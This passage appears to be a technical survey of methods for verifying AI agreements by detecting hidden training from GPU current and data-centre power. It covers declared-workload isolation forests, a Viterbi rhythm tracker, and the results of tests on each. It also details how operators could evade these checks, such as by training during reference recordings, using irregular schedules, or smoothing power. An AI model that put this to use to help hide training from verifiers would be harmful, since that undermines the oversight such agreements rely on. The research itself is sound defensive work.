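It is also uncertain how well a classifier trained on one set of programs works on another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published forest classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The version hardened against evasion labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training, while the version trained without examples of evasion missed one hidden training run entirely.

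## Laboratory tests of comparing activity with declared work

A classifier that detects training must handle every way an operator might disguise it, and it does worst on disguises missing from its training data. A verifier could instead record what the permitted work looks like and flag everything that doesn't match. This method needs no examples of hidden training, but the recording must be trustworthy even though it is made on machines the operator controls.

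### Origin of the idea

Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for agreements between states that don't trust each other. They saw two weaknesses in a classifier that a verifier trains on its own chips. The operator may use different models, software or even chips, so the classifier may not work on the operator's workloads. A government may also be willing to accept slower training to make it look like inference. In their example, training has a utilization of 40 percent and inference 20 percent. Reducing training's utilization to match inference would double its duration, which might not be enough to deter a state.

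One proposal gives inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. They confirm that a group of chips is running a specific workload, such as inference on a particular model, and record the chips' power draw and other external signals. After that, they no longer see the code and only check that the signals stay close to the recording. To hide training, the operator has to imitate the signals of that workload on that hardware, which leaves much less freedom than only having to look unlike training. If the signals stop matching, inspectors read the code to find out whether the operator broke the agreement or just changed its software. Every new kind of work needs a new recording.

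The temporary access is still a large concession, because the code and weights of a leading model are among an operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until what they have learned is out of date. The two researchers also expect a model's signals to be nearly the same whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record them using harmless data. They think the method could be ready in under two years. They leave open which signals to measure, how finely to define a workload, whether each workload's signals are distinctive enough, and how to respond to an alarm.

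*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a variant in which the verifier runs the declared work on its own similar chips, in a secure facility, and records the signals there. The operator can't interfere with this recording, but it has to hold for a different set of chips, and it could be wrong if somebody had secretly altered the hardware. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier use the result to account for chip time, by counting the hours when chips were active and subtracting those whose signals match declared work.

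Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and 97 percent of those hours match the declared work. At 40 percent utilization, the other 216,000 chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The calculation fails if an operator can complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing its signals, and Baker and colleagues call for research on whether that is possible.

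### The recordings

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tested this kind of check with signals measured outside the chip. Kimpson tested it with an H200 and the same kind of current probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, but took about 200,000 readings a second instead of 10 million. The 62 runs total 23.4 hours. Kimpson recorded continuously instead of making separate five-second recordings, so that training could start and stop in the middle of declared inference, as it might in a real data centre.

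All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and GPU idling. The other runs were undisguised training, work unrelated to AI, and five types of evasion. Training shared the GPU with inference in two of these types and ran alone, with altered timing or a lower power limit, in the other three.

Kimpson cut the current into five-second windows and described each with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

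### Scoring a window with an isolation forest

The check uses an isolation forest, one of the three methods that the fault detector Unveil combines. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, describes the standard algorithm. Each tree starts from a random sample of the reference windows. The algorithm picks a random feature and a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, then splits the windows at that cut-off. It repeats this within each group until every window is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

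To score a new window, the algorithm sends it through the same cuts and counts how many it passes before it reaches the end of a branch. The fewer the cuts, the higher the score:

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the number of cuts averaged over all the trees, and c is the average to expect for a sample of that size. For the usual sample of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5.1 scores 0.71.

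Kimpson's forest has 500 trees, built from 680 windows (57 minutes) of decode, prefill and idle. Kimpson then scored another 340 windows of decode and idle from a different day and set the threshold at 0.629 (about 6.9 cuts), the score that 5 percent of them exceeded. The separate recordings are necessary because a forest gives lower scores to the windows it was built from than to new ones. A threshold based on the original windows would be too low and cause false alarms.

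For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window starts every second, and each window that scores above the threshold is flagged. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends after five in a row score below the threshold. This rule mainly removes isolated flags. Three flags are much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because neighbouring windows overlap by four seconds.

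### Detection and false alarms

The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9 percent of windows for each other type of evasion. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones. The detection rates are slightly less certain than the false-alarm rates, because Kimpson measured most of them on recordings made while the method was in development.

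The test day also included 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared decode, for 5.1 seconds to four minutes at a time. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. This delay is shorter than one window, so windows that were still mostly inference must have exceeded the threshold. In 47 of the 188 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected but excluded them from the median delay.

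These results held across a range of settings. Kimpson varied the share of reference windows above the threshold from 1 to 10 percent and, separately, the alarm rule from two flags in three windows to five in five. At every setting, the monitor detected all 188 episodes and raised at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle.

With the standard settings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm occurred during that time. The monitor watched decode for only 28.5 minutes. It raised no alarm in that time, but this is too short to show that alarms are rare. If false alarms come at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

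chance of no alarm = e^(−rT)

This chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. For T = 0.475 hours, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day, per GPU. To lower the bound to one a day, the monitor would have to watch decode on one GPU for three days without a false alarm. Lowering it to one a month would take three months, though a verifier could collect the hours faster by watching many GPUs. Even at one a month per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 300 false alarms a day. The test day included no prefill, so the false alarm rate on prefill is unknown.

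Declared and hidden work also had close scores. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decode run. The hidden run closest to declared work never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold varied from 0.545 to 0.641, so at its highest it was only 0.017 below that run's lowest score.

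Some of this uncertainty comes from the recording equipment, which had no filter to remove fluctuations faster than about 100,000 cycles a second, half the sampling rate. Without a filter, these fluctuations appear in the recording as slower ones. They add at most 0.32 percent to the variance of the signal during training, but an idle GPU draws so little current that their variance could be up to 13 times that of the real signal. The idle recordings largely determine the threshold, so better equipment might change it.

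### Loud and silent failures

The method depends on its reference recordings, one group used to build the forest and another to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when one or both groups are incomplete.

| Forest built from | Threshold set with | Windows of training beside inference flagged | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | One, on idle |
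| Decode | Decode | 100% | Almost constant on idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | None |

Suppose an honest operator declares decode, prefill and idle, but the inspectors record only decode. The monitor then treats idle as undeclared work and is in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see at once that something is wrong with it.

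If the inspectors also record idle but use it only to set the threshold, the threshold becomes too high. A forest built from decode alone gives idle a high score because idle looks very different from decode. Half the windows used to set the threshold are idle, so the score that 5 percent of all these windows exceed is an idle score, and the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786. No window of training beside inference reaches that level, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on decode or idle, so a verifier would see the same results as if the monitor worked and the operator was honest. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. Prefill was also missing from both parts of the reference, but the higher threshold hid that mistake by letting prefill pass unflagged.

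A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure by training during the recording. Kimpson estimated how much training this would take by adding training windows to each part of the reference. Training has to make up only about 5 percent of the windows to raise the threshold. With 18 training windows added to the 340 declared ones, or 90 seconds in about half an hour, the detection rate for the hardest hidden run fell to zero.

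When undisguised training made up 7 percent of the forest's windows, the monitor no longer flagged a run that updated all the model's weights, but it still flagged every window of adapter training. Detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero only at 60 percent. Kimpson chose the added windows at random, and an operator who chose them carefully might need fewer.

The 7 percent result also limits the kind of rule this check can enforce. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the reference would have to include them, and the monitor might then accept larger runs that looked similar. The check is better suited to chips that are supposed to do no training.

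### Recording a sound reference

The verifier has to witness the recording, with enough access to the software to be sure that nothing else is running on the GPU. Trust then has to be established for a few supervised sessions rather than for months of operation. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, a warhead that all sides accept as genuine. The hard part of that method is proving that the template is genuine.

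Once the monitor is running, the verifier should test it on known training work. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100 percent of undisguised training windows, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. Undisguised training doesn't expose every fault, however. When 18 windows of training had raised the threshold just enough to hide the run that was hardest to detect, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 percent of undisguised training. The test therefore has to include training that looks as similar to declared work as the verifier can make it. This means the verifier still needs some examples of evasion, even if it chose this method to avoid collecting them.

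The recording should also cover several days. In a side experiment, Kimpson built small references from ten windows of decode, all from one run on one day. On average, they flagged 29 percent of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. These references covered only about four minutes each and used a different flagging rule, so their error rates would probably be lower with more data. The full reference, which included decode from several days, flagged 5 of 850 decode windows over five days, and each was the first window of its run. Three of those five decode runs were part of the reference, which made the test easier.

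Idle periods varied more from day to day. The full reference flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next. No experiment has followed a reference for longer than a few days, but an agreement would need one that lasts for months. Tests by Köhler and colleagues suggest that software updates are one likely cause of change, and each update might require a new recording and another inspection.

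### A retest of the published current classifiers

Kimpson also tested the classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's earlier study of electrical current on the new recordings. These classifiers had been 97 percent accurate on the kind of data they were trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings, so Kimpson could refit both main versions, one trained without examples of evasion and one trained with them. The table gives the share of windows that each version labelled as training.

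| New recordings | Trained without evasion | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |

A verifier could not have known in advance which version would fail on prefill and which on hidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp's own inference recordings resembled prefill, and some of their evasions mixed this kind of inference with training, so hardening may have taught the classifier to treat prefill itself as suspicious.

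The hardened version's false-alarm rate was 16.7 percent across decode and prefill together, but this average conceals the problem because there were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows.

Some of the disagreement may come from Kimpson's refitting, which used fewer features and a lower sampling rate and reached 91 percent accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The two sets of recordings were also filtered differently. To rule out a difference in hardware, Kimpson followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design to make 300 new recordings on the same GPU and probe as the declared work, and trained another classifier on them. With its threshold set on the declared work, this classifier flagged all the prefill and only 0.6 percent of the hardest hidden run. So the classifier can fail even on the hardware it was trained on if its training data don't include the operator's actual work.

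A classifier that Kimpson trained on the monitored GPU, using the declared work and examples of training and evasion, did nearly as well as the declared-work check. It detected all 188 episodes and all the training run alongside inference, and its lowest detection rate for any run was 76 percent. It raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of decode and the check raised none, but that is too little data to rank the two methods. The check's clearer advantage is that it needs only recordings of permitted work, while the classifier also needs examples of training from the same GPU.

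### What an alarm means

A classifier's alarm means that the GPU appears to be training, while an alarm from the declared-work check means only that the GPU is doing something that isn't in the reference. During undeclared non-AI work, the check was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while the classifier trained on the same GPU raised no alarm. The check also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them, so no model was trained.

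A higher score doesn't make training more likely, since hidden training and non-AI work had similar scores. This is partly because an isolation forest makes all its cuts within the range of the reference, so windows far outside that range end up in the same outermost branches, even if they have little in common.

Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these inspections, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Examples include signs of tampering with the agency's equipment and unreported changes in how a facility operates. Inspectors follow up on such findings before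 they draw a conclusion, and an inconsistency in the records may have an innocent cause.

An alarm on a GPU would start a similar inquiry. The operator might explain that an engineer ran a test and forgot to declare it, and the inspectors would then have to decide how much code they needed to see. False alarms would start inquiries too, so the false-alarm rate determines how many inspectors the agreement needs and how often the operator has to reveal sensitive code.

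This arrangement works only if the agreement requires operators to declare everything. A company that watches its own cluster for anomalies can't list every legitimate program in advance, so unfamiliar work is often harmless. Under a full declaration, unfamiliar work breaks the rules whatever its purpose. Declarations also strengthen energy-based checks, because Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden computation falls sharply if the verifier can re-run the declared work.

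### From one GPU to a cluster

Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model. An AI company serves many models to a changing number of users, and the reference would have to include each kind of work. Even for a single model, decode for one user may look different from decode for hundreds. With a broader reference, more kinds of hidden training would probably resemble declared work. The margin was already small with three declared workloads, and Kimpson didn't test how it changes as more are added.

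No operator in the experiment adapted to the check. Kimpson chose the evasions without tuning them to lower the score, and they didn't include adapter training mixed with inference, which was the hardest type for earlier classifiers to detect. The detection rate of 99.9 percent therefore applies to an operator who doesn't know how the monitor works. Scher and Thiergart assumed a much stronger opponent, a state with skilled engineers that can run any code.

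A cluster offers signals that a single GPU doesn't. Scher and Thiergart wanted to record traffic between chips as well as power. They estimated that a group of 128 H100s training a model with 405 billion weights alongside other groups would exchange 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same group would need about 85 kilobytes a second to receive text for inference. Methods that reduce communication during training might cut this difference by a factor of 10,000, but training would still need about 150 times as much traffic as inference. Kimpson's probe measured only the current in one GPU's supply cable, so the experiment couldn't test whether also measuring network traffic would make hidden training easier to find.

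## Simulation: finding training in a data centre's total power

A verifier could put a meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building instead of fitting a probe to every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could still reveal a large training run. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power traces.

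### What survives at the building's meter

Much of the detail in a GPU's current is missing from the building's meter readings. Power supplies smooth out the fastest fluctuations, and each reading combines the power of thousands of chips. The meter might take ten readings a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp's probe on a single GPU took 10 million a second. The optimizer update, the clearest sign of training in their recordings, would mostly fall between two meter readings.

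The meter can still detect changes in power that many chips make at the same time, and Vercellino and colleagues found that power rises and falls together across the nodes of a training run. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 300 W in step, the total varies by 3 MW, compared with only about 30 kW (300 W times the square root of 10,000) if they vary independently.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, 2025) analysed power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

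A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. Training that repeats a cycle every second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line. Inference for thousands of unrelated users should spread its variation over many frequencies and produce no line.

### The simulated data centre

The training half of the model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether AI data centres could destabilize the power grid. In its simulation of the western US grid, seven 1-gigawatt data centres made the grid's frequency swing by up to about 0.2 Hz. That is as wide as the entire range that Jensen and colleagues say the US grid must stay within, 59.9 to 60.1 Hz.

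In Ko and Zhu's model, each training step lasts

T = 1 / (f × (1 + ξ))

seconds. The base frequency f is between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and stays the same for the whole run. The random number ξ, typically about 0.1 in size, changes with every step. The GPUs compute at high power for 55 to 80 percent of the step, and power then falls by 30 percent on average while they communicate. If f is 0.8 Hz and ξ is 0.1, the step lasts 1.14 seconds. With a computing share of 70 percent, power is high for 0.80 seconds and low for 0.34.

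Fine-tuning follows the same pattern with slower cycles and deeper drops. Ko and Zhu assumed that one large run uses 90 percent of the AI power, and that smaller training runs and fine-tuning use 5 percent each. They call this split an educated estimate. They couldn't compare the model with measurements of whole data centres because companies keep those secret. The model's output resembles published power traces, and researchers from Meta and Amazon's cloud division told them it matched their experience.

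Real training also speeds up and slows down. Every step must wait for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. The random number ξ can't represent this, since its effects average out over many steps. Kimpson and colleagues therefore let the base frequency drift away from its average and gradually return, over about 50 steps.

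Ko and Zhu left out inference, which they expected to be small and to run on separate hardware, so Kimpson and colleagues had to construct their own inference signal. It combines a steady load of half the peak power, broad random fluctuations for decode, and short pulses for prefill. They deliberately made the fluctuations large enough that inference varies more than training in the range of frequencies they searched. But they gave inference no regular rhythm, and they haven't checked the signal against recordings. The results depend heavily on the lack of a regular rhythm, because the detector works by finding one. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* recordings, inference did produce a repeating pattern when the server handled requests in fixed groups.

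In the simulated training case, the meter measures the total power of one large training run, four small ones and four fine-tuning runs. In the innocent case, inference replaces the large run and the other eight runs stay. The detector therefore has to find one strong line among several weak ones.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Sonar operators have a similar problem when listening for a ship whose engine changes speed, as do physicists searching for gravitational waves from spinning stars. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed the method both fields use, a Viterbi tracker, which follows a line as it moves.

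The tracker first cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping 16-second frames, with a new frame starting every eight seconds. It then calculates the power spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

Next, it compares the strength S of each frequency with the median strength in the same frame:

L = ln(S / median)

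A frequency 12 times as strong as the median has an L of about 2.5. If all frequencies become stronger together, for instance because the building is busier, L doesn't change.

The tracker then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

The path loses one point for each 0.0625 Hz it moves between neighbouring frames, so it can follow a strong line that drifts but gains little by jumping between random peaks.

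This example uses three frames, three frequencies and invented values of L.

| Frame | 0.8750 Hz | 0.9375 Hz | 1.0000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

For each frequency in a frame, the tracker keeps only the highest total of any path ending there. In frame 2, a path can reach 0.9375 Hz by staying there, with 0.5 points so far, or by moving up from 0.8750 Hz, with 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points. The tracker keeps the second option, and the total becomes 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3. Moving up again in frame 3 gives 4.3 − 1 + 2.6 = 5.9, the highest total in that frame, so V is 5.9/3 = 1.97. The best path that never moves stays at 0.9375 Hz and gets 3.7 points, or a V of 1.23.

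This method is called dynamic programming. A five-minute trace has about 10^49 possible paths, but the tracker finds the best one with fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

Every trace has a best path, even if it only connects random peaks. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold at the score that 1 percent of traces without training exceeded. In one of their examples, the threshold was 0.91 and an inference trace scored 0.73.

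### Detection in five-minute windows

The tracker detected every simulated training run when the frequency typically strayed by up to 0.4 Hz from its average. It detected 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz, which is as large as the highest base frequency in the model. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a simpler method based on the highest peak in the spectrum of the whole trace. It detected 98 percent of runs when there was no drift, 59 percent when the drift was 0.1 Hz, and 23 percent when it was 0.4 Hz. Drift spreads the spectral line over several frequencies, so no single peak stands out.

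They also calculated how well a nearly ideal detector would perform if given the exact average spectrum of both cases. It detected every trace at every level of drift, so simulated training and inference are easy to separate in principle, as expected when only one of them has a strong rhythm.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 200 innocent traces, two of which exceeded the threshold.

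### The slowest meter that works

A meter that averages its readings weakens fast swings. If it averages over τ seconds, the share of a swing at frequency f that remains is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz rhythm over 0.1 seconds leaves 98 percent of the swing, and averaging over 0.5 seconds leaves 64 percent. Averaging over a full second leaves none of it, because every reading covers one complete cycle. The tracker's detection rate was 94 percent with half-second averages and 32 percent with one-second averages.

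The tracker also needed at least two readings a second. With only one, its detection rate fell to 33 percent. At two readings a second, rhythms above 1 Hz appear as slower ones (1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz), but the tracker still finds them at the lower frequency. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

Such a meter is cheap and ordinary. Copos and Peisert's meter on a supercomputer rack took 120 readings a second. But many existing power readings are too infrequent or too smoothed, including the H100's default NVML reading and the once-a-minute readings at Brookhaven. Utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter.

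Grid companies may end up installing something similar. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, issued an alert called *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. NERC asked grid companies to install continuous recorders at data centres and to find out whether each facility is for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or something else. They would then have both a declaration of each facility's work and a recording of its power use. However, the alert isn't binding, and the number of readings per second is to be settled site by site.

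The wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter can also suppress some frequencies more than others. In the simulation, losing half the signal around the training frequency made almost no difference. Losing 90 percent or more near 1 Hz reduced the detection rate to between 45 and 63 percent.

### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knows exactly how the tracker works and tries to defeat it. They tested eight evasion strategies at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker still found at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of them. Seven of the eight strategies hid a large share of windows from simpler fixed-frequency tests.

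Only strategies that made the training schedule highly irregular had much effect on the tracker. The most effective one had two versions.

| Type of disguise | Five-minute windows hidden | Cost to the operator | Runs caught within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | up to 24% | 159% more time | not tested |
| Irregular work, version A | 55% | 267% more compute | 100% |
| Irregular work, version B | 73% | 93% more compute | 87% |

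Neither version of irregular work slows the GPUs down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. To measure this effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, three times with each schedule. They then worked out how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same final error. If disguised training needs 93 percent more computing, a 30-day run would take 58 days on the same chips. When they tuned the training settings separately for ordinary and disguised training, the extra computing needed for version B fell to 81 percent.

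The extra work would also count towards a limit on total compute. A run that needs 0.6 × 10^25 operations without a disguise would need about 1.2 × 10^25 with version B, which would take it over the EU's threshold.

It isn't clear that the overhead would be the same for a frontier model. Kimpson and colleagues used a formula to predict the overhead of version A, and it gave 53 to 184 percent, depending on how noisy the model's gradients are. For their own small model, it predicted 163 percent, well below the 267 percent they measured.

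The last column of the table comes from combining the evidence of many windows. The monitor compares each window's score with those of 5,000 innocent windows and calculates

p = (1 + number of innocent windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001

e = 1 / (2√p)

The detector multiplies the e values of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent windows has an e of about 35. Two in a row give a product of about 1,250, so undisguised training could set off the alarm within ten minutes. A window with a middling score has a p of 0.5 and an e of 0.71, which lowers the product.

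For innocent windows, e averages about 1. If the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the monitor runs. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the monitor raised three false alarms. False alarms could be more frequent in a real data centre, because a harmless load with a regular rhythm might run for a week and raise the score of every window.

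Against version B, the monitor caught 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the others, because for 25 of the 200 runs the product didn't grow on average, so the alarm might never come. A more sensitive tracker, which adds up the evidence from all paths instead of using just the best one, raised the share of version B windows detected from 28 percent to only 36 percent. An operator willing to use nearly twice the compute could therefore hide some runs from this kind of monitor indefinitely. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test combinations of strategies, which might hide more runs.

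The tracker found every run even when the large run's share of AI power fell from 90 percent to as little as 20 percent. But the simulation gave the freed share to other training and fine-tuning runs rather than to inference, so the result doesn't show how small a training run the tracker could find in a data centre that mostly runs inference for customers.

### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker can show that something in the building repeats about once a second, but a training run isn't the only possible cause. To see whether more information would help, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that also use features such as the shape of each cycle. All three separated training from the simulated inference perfectly.

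The next test used five loads that don't train a model: a run that calculates weight updates and throws them away, a run that only calculates gradients, a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that keeps switching between two levels, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of each load as training.

The first of these loads could only have produced this result, because the simulation gives it exactly the same power pattern as training. The simulation also models the non-AI program as training, but with more gradual changes in power. So the test shows that a power meter can't distinguish between loads with the same rhythm, but not how often innocent data centres have such loads.

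On a real A100, the card's own power management produced fluctuations between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different cards aren't synchronized. In a cluster of 10,000 cards, the combined fluctuation would be about 100 times smaller, relative to the training rhythm, than on a single card.

Bulk inference is likely to be a more serious source of false alarms. Many GPUs may start and finish together when a company runs millions of test questions through a model in equal batches, or when a group of servers does only prefill. A verifier could list the frequencies that harmless work produces in each building and ignore them, but it would need access to the hardware to make the list, and it would also ignore any training signal at those frequencies.

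A facility may also have permission to fine-tune models or do small training runs. These produce lines too, and the tracker doesn't measure how much computing a line represents.

### Power smoothing for the grid

The power swings that reveal training can also damage generators and transformers, so operators have good reasons to remove them even if they aren't hiding anything. Choukse and colleagues give an example of the limits a utility may set on fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The tracker searches only within that frequency range.

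Engineers can smooth the power at several points between the chip and the grid, and the point they choose determines where a verifier could still find the rhythm.

| Method | Cost or limit | Where the original swing remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations on the GPU | extra energy, up to 5% slower training | nowhere outside the GPU |
| Minimum power level set on the GPU | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | nowhere outside the GPU, but a smaller swing reaches the meter |
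| Capacitors in the rack | small energy store | between the power supply and the GPUs |
| Batteries for the whole site | purchase and wear | between the batteries and the racks |

The minimum power level, a feature of NVIDIA's GB200, can be set no higher than 90 percent of the GPU's rated power. Short peaks can reach 110 percent, so even at that setting, swings of about 20 percent of rated power can get through and could leave a line in the power spectrum.

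Capacitors are standard in the newer GB300 racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives their capacity as 65 joules per GPU. In a training test, power supplies with such capacitors cut peak demand by 30 percent and largely removed the fast fluctuations from the rack's power draw. Jensen and colleagues say the same capacitors cover only about 60 milliseconds. The two descriptions are compatible, because 65 joules can replace all of a 1,000 W GPU's power for 65 milliseconds or a small part of it for much longer.

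Suppose such a GPU draws 1,000 W for 0.7 seconds and 700 W for 0.3 seconds, as in Ko and Zhu's model. The average is 910 W, so to keep the supply at that level, the capacitors have to provide 90 W for 0.7 seconds, or 63 joules. They could just about do this if they could deliver all the energy they store. If power fell by 80 percent instead of 30, they would need to provide 168 joules, and a good part of the swing would still reach the meter.

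The tracker can still work after heavy smoothing if the smoothing weakens all frequencies equally, because it only compares frequencies with each other. In the simulation, the background fluctuations in training power were about 1,000 times stronger in the spectrum than the meter's noise, so smoothing would have to shrink the swings roughly 30-fold before the noise matched them. In a real building, cooling equipment and other unsmoothed loads might hide the line with less smoothing than that. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate an energy store large enough to remove the swing entirely, but they acknowledge that it would erase the signal at the building's meter.

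A verifier could respond by moving the meter to the other side of the energy store, or by measuring the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is practical for a large battery outside the building. But if the store consists of capacitors inside the racks, the verifier needs a meter in every rack it wants to check, which removes much of the advantage over probes on the GPUs.

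Some operators already smooth their power draw. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that Meta's engineers wrote a setting that generates filler calculations, and that xAI chose Tesla's large batteries for its Colossus cluster in Memphis. But the practice wasn't universal in mid-2026. The *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* refers to significant oscillations, within seconds, that NERC had observed in large loads.

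The training rhythm will probably become weaker at the building's meter as binding grid rules take effect, even where nobody is trying to hide it. In July 2026, FERC, the US energy regulator, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which gives NERC until 31 December to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, sent FERC separate proposals in November. The *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) from CAISO, California's grid operator, would limit how quickly large loads may change their power.

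### Slow and unsynchronized training

The tracker searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but some large runs probably have slower ones. Choukse and colleagues report that power dips can come once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on job size. In a commercial rack recording that Jensen and colleagues used to test their smoothing equipment, the deepest dips were about 22 seconds apart, or 0.045 Hz.

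A rough calculation also points to slower steps. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and processes 16 million tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, each step takes 3.8 × 10^19 operations. On 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, that takes about six seconds, which gives a rhythm of 0.16 Hz. Power may also vary faster within a step, but the simulation includes only one cycle per step.

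The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz, the lowest frequency the tracker now searches. A frame would have to last 110 seconds to contain five 22-second cycles, and a five-minute trace would hold only four overlapping frames of that length. Traces of an hour or more would solve this, and a run that lasts months leaves plenty of time to collect them. Kimpson and colleagues did not test the tracker at such low frequencies.

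In asynchronous training, GPUs update the weights without waiting for one another, so their power swings partly cancel. Kimpson and colleagues left this kind of training out of their main tests. As a stand-in for it, they simulated training with a strongly drifting and slipping rhythm. One of their three classifiers detected all of the simulated traces, and the other two detected 47 and 59 percent.

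Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods can make a model less accurate or slow its learning, which has discouraged their use. But they urge AI developers to explore less synchronized training for the sake of the grid.
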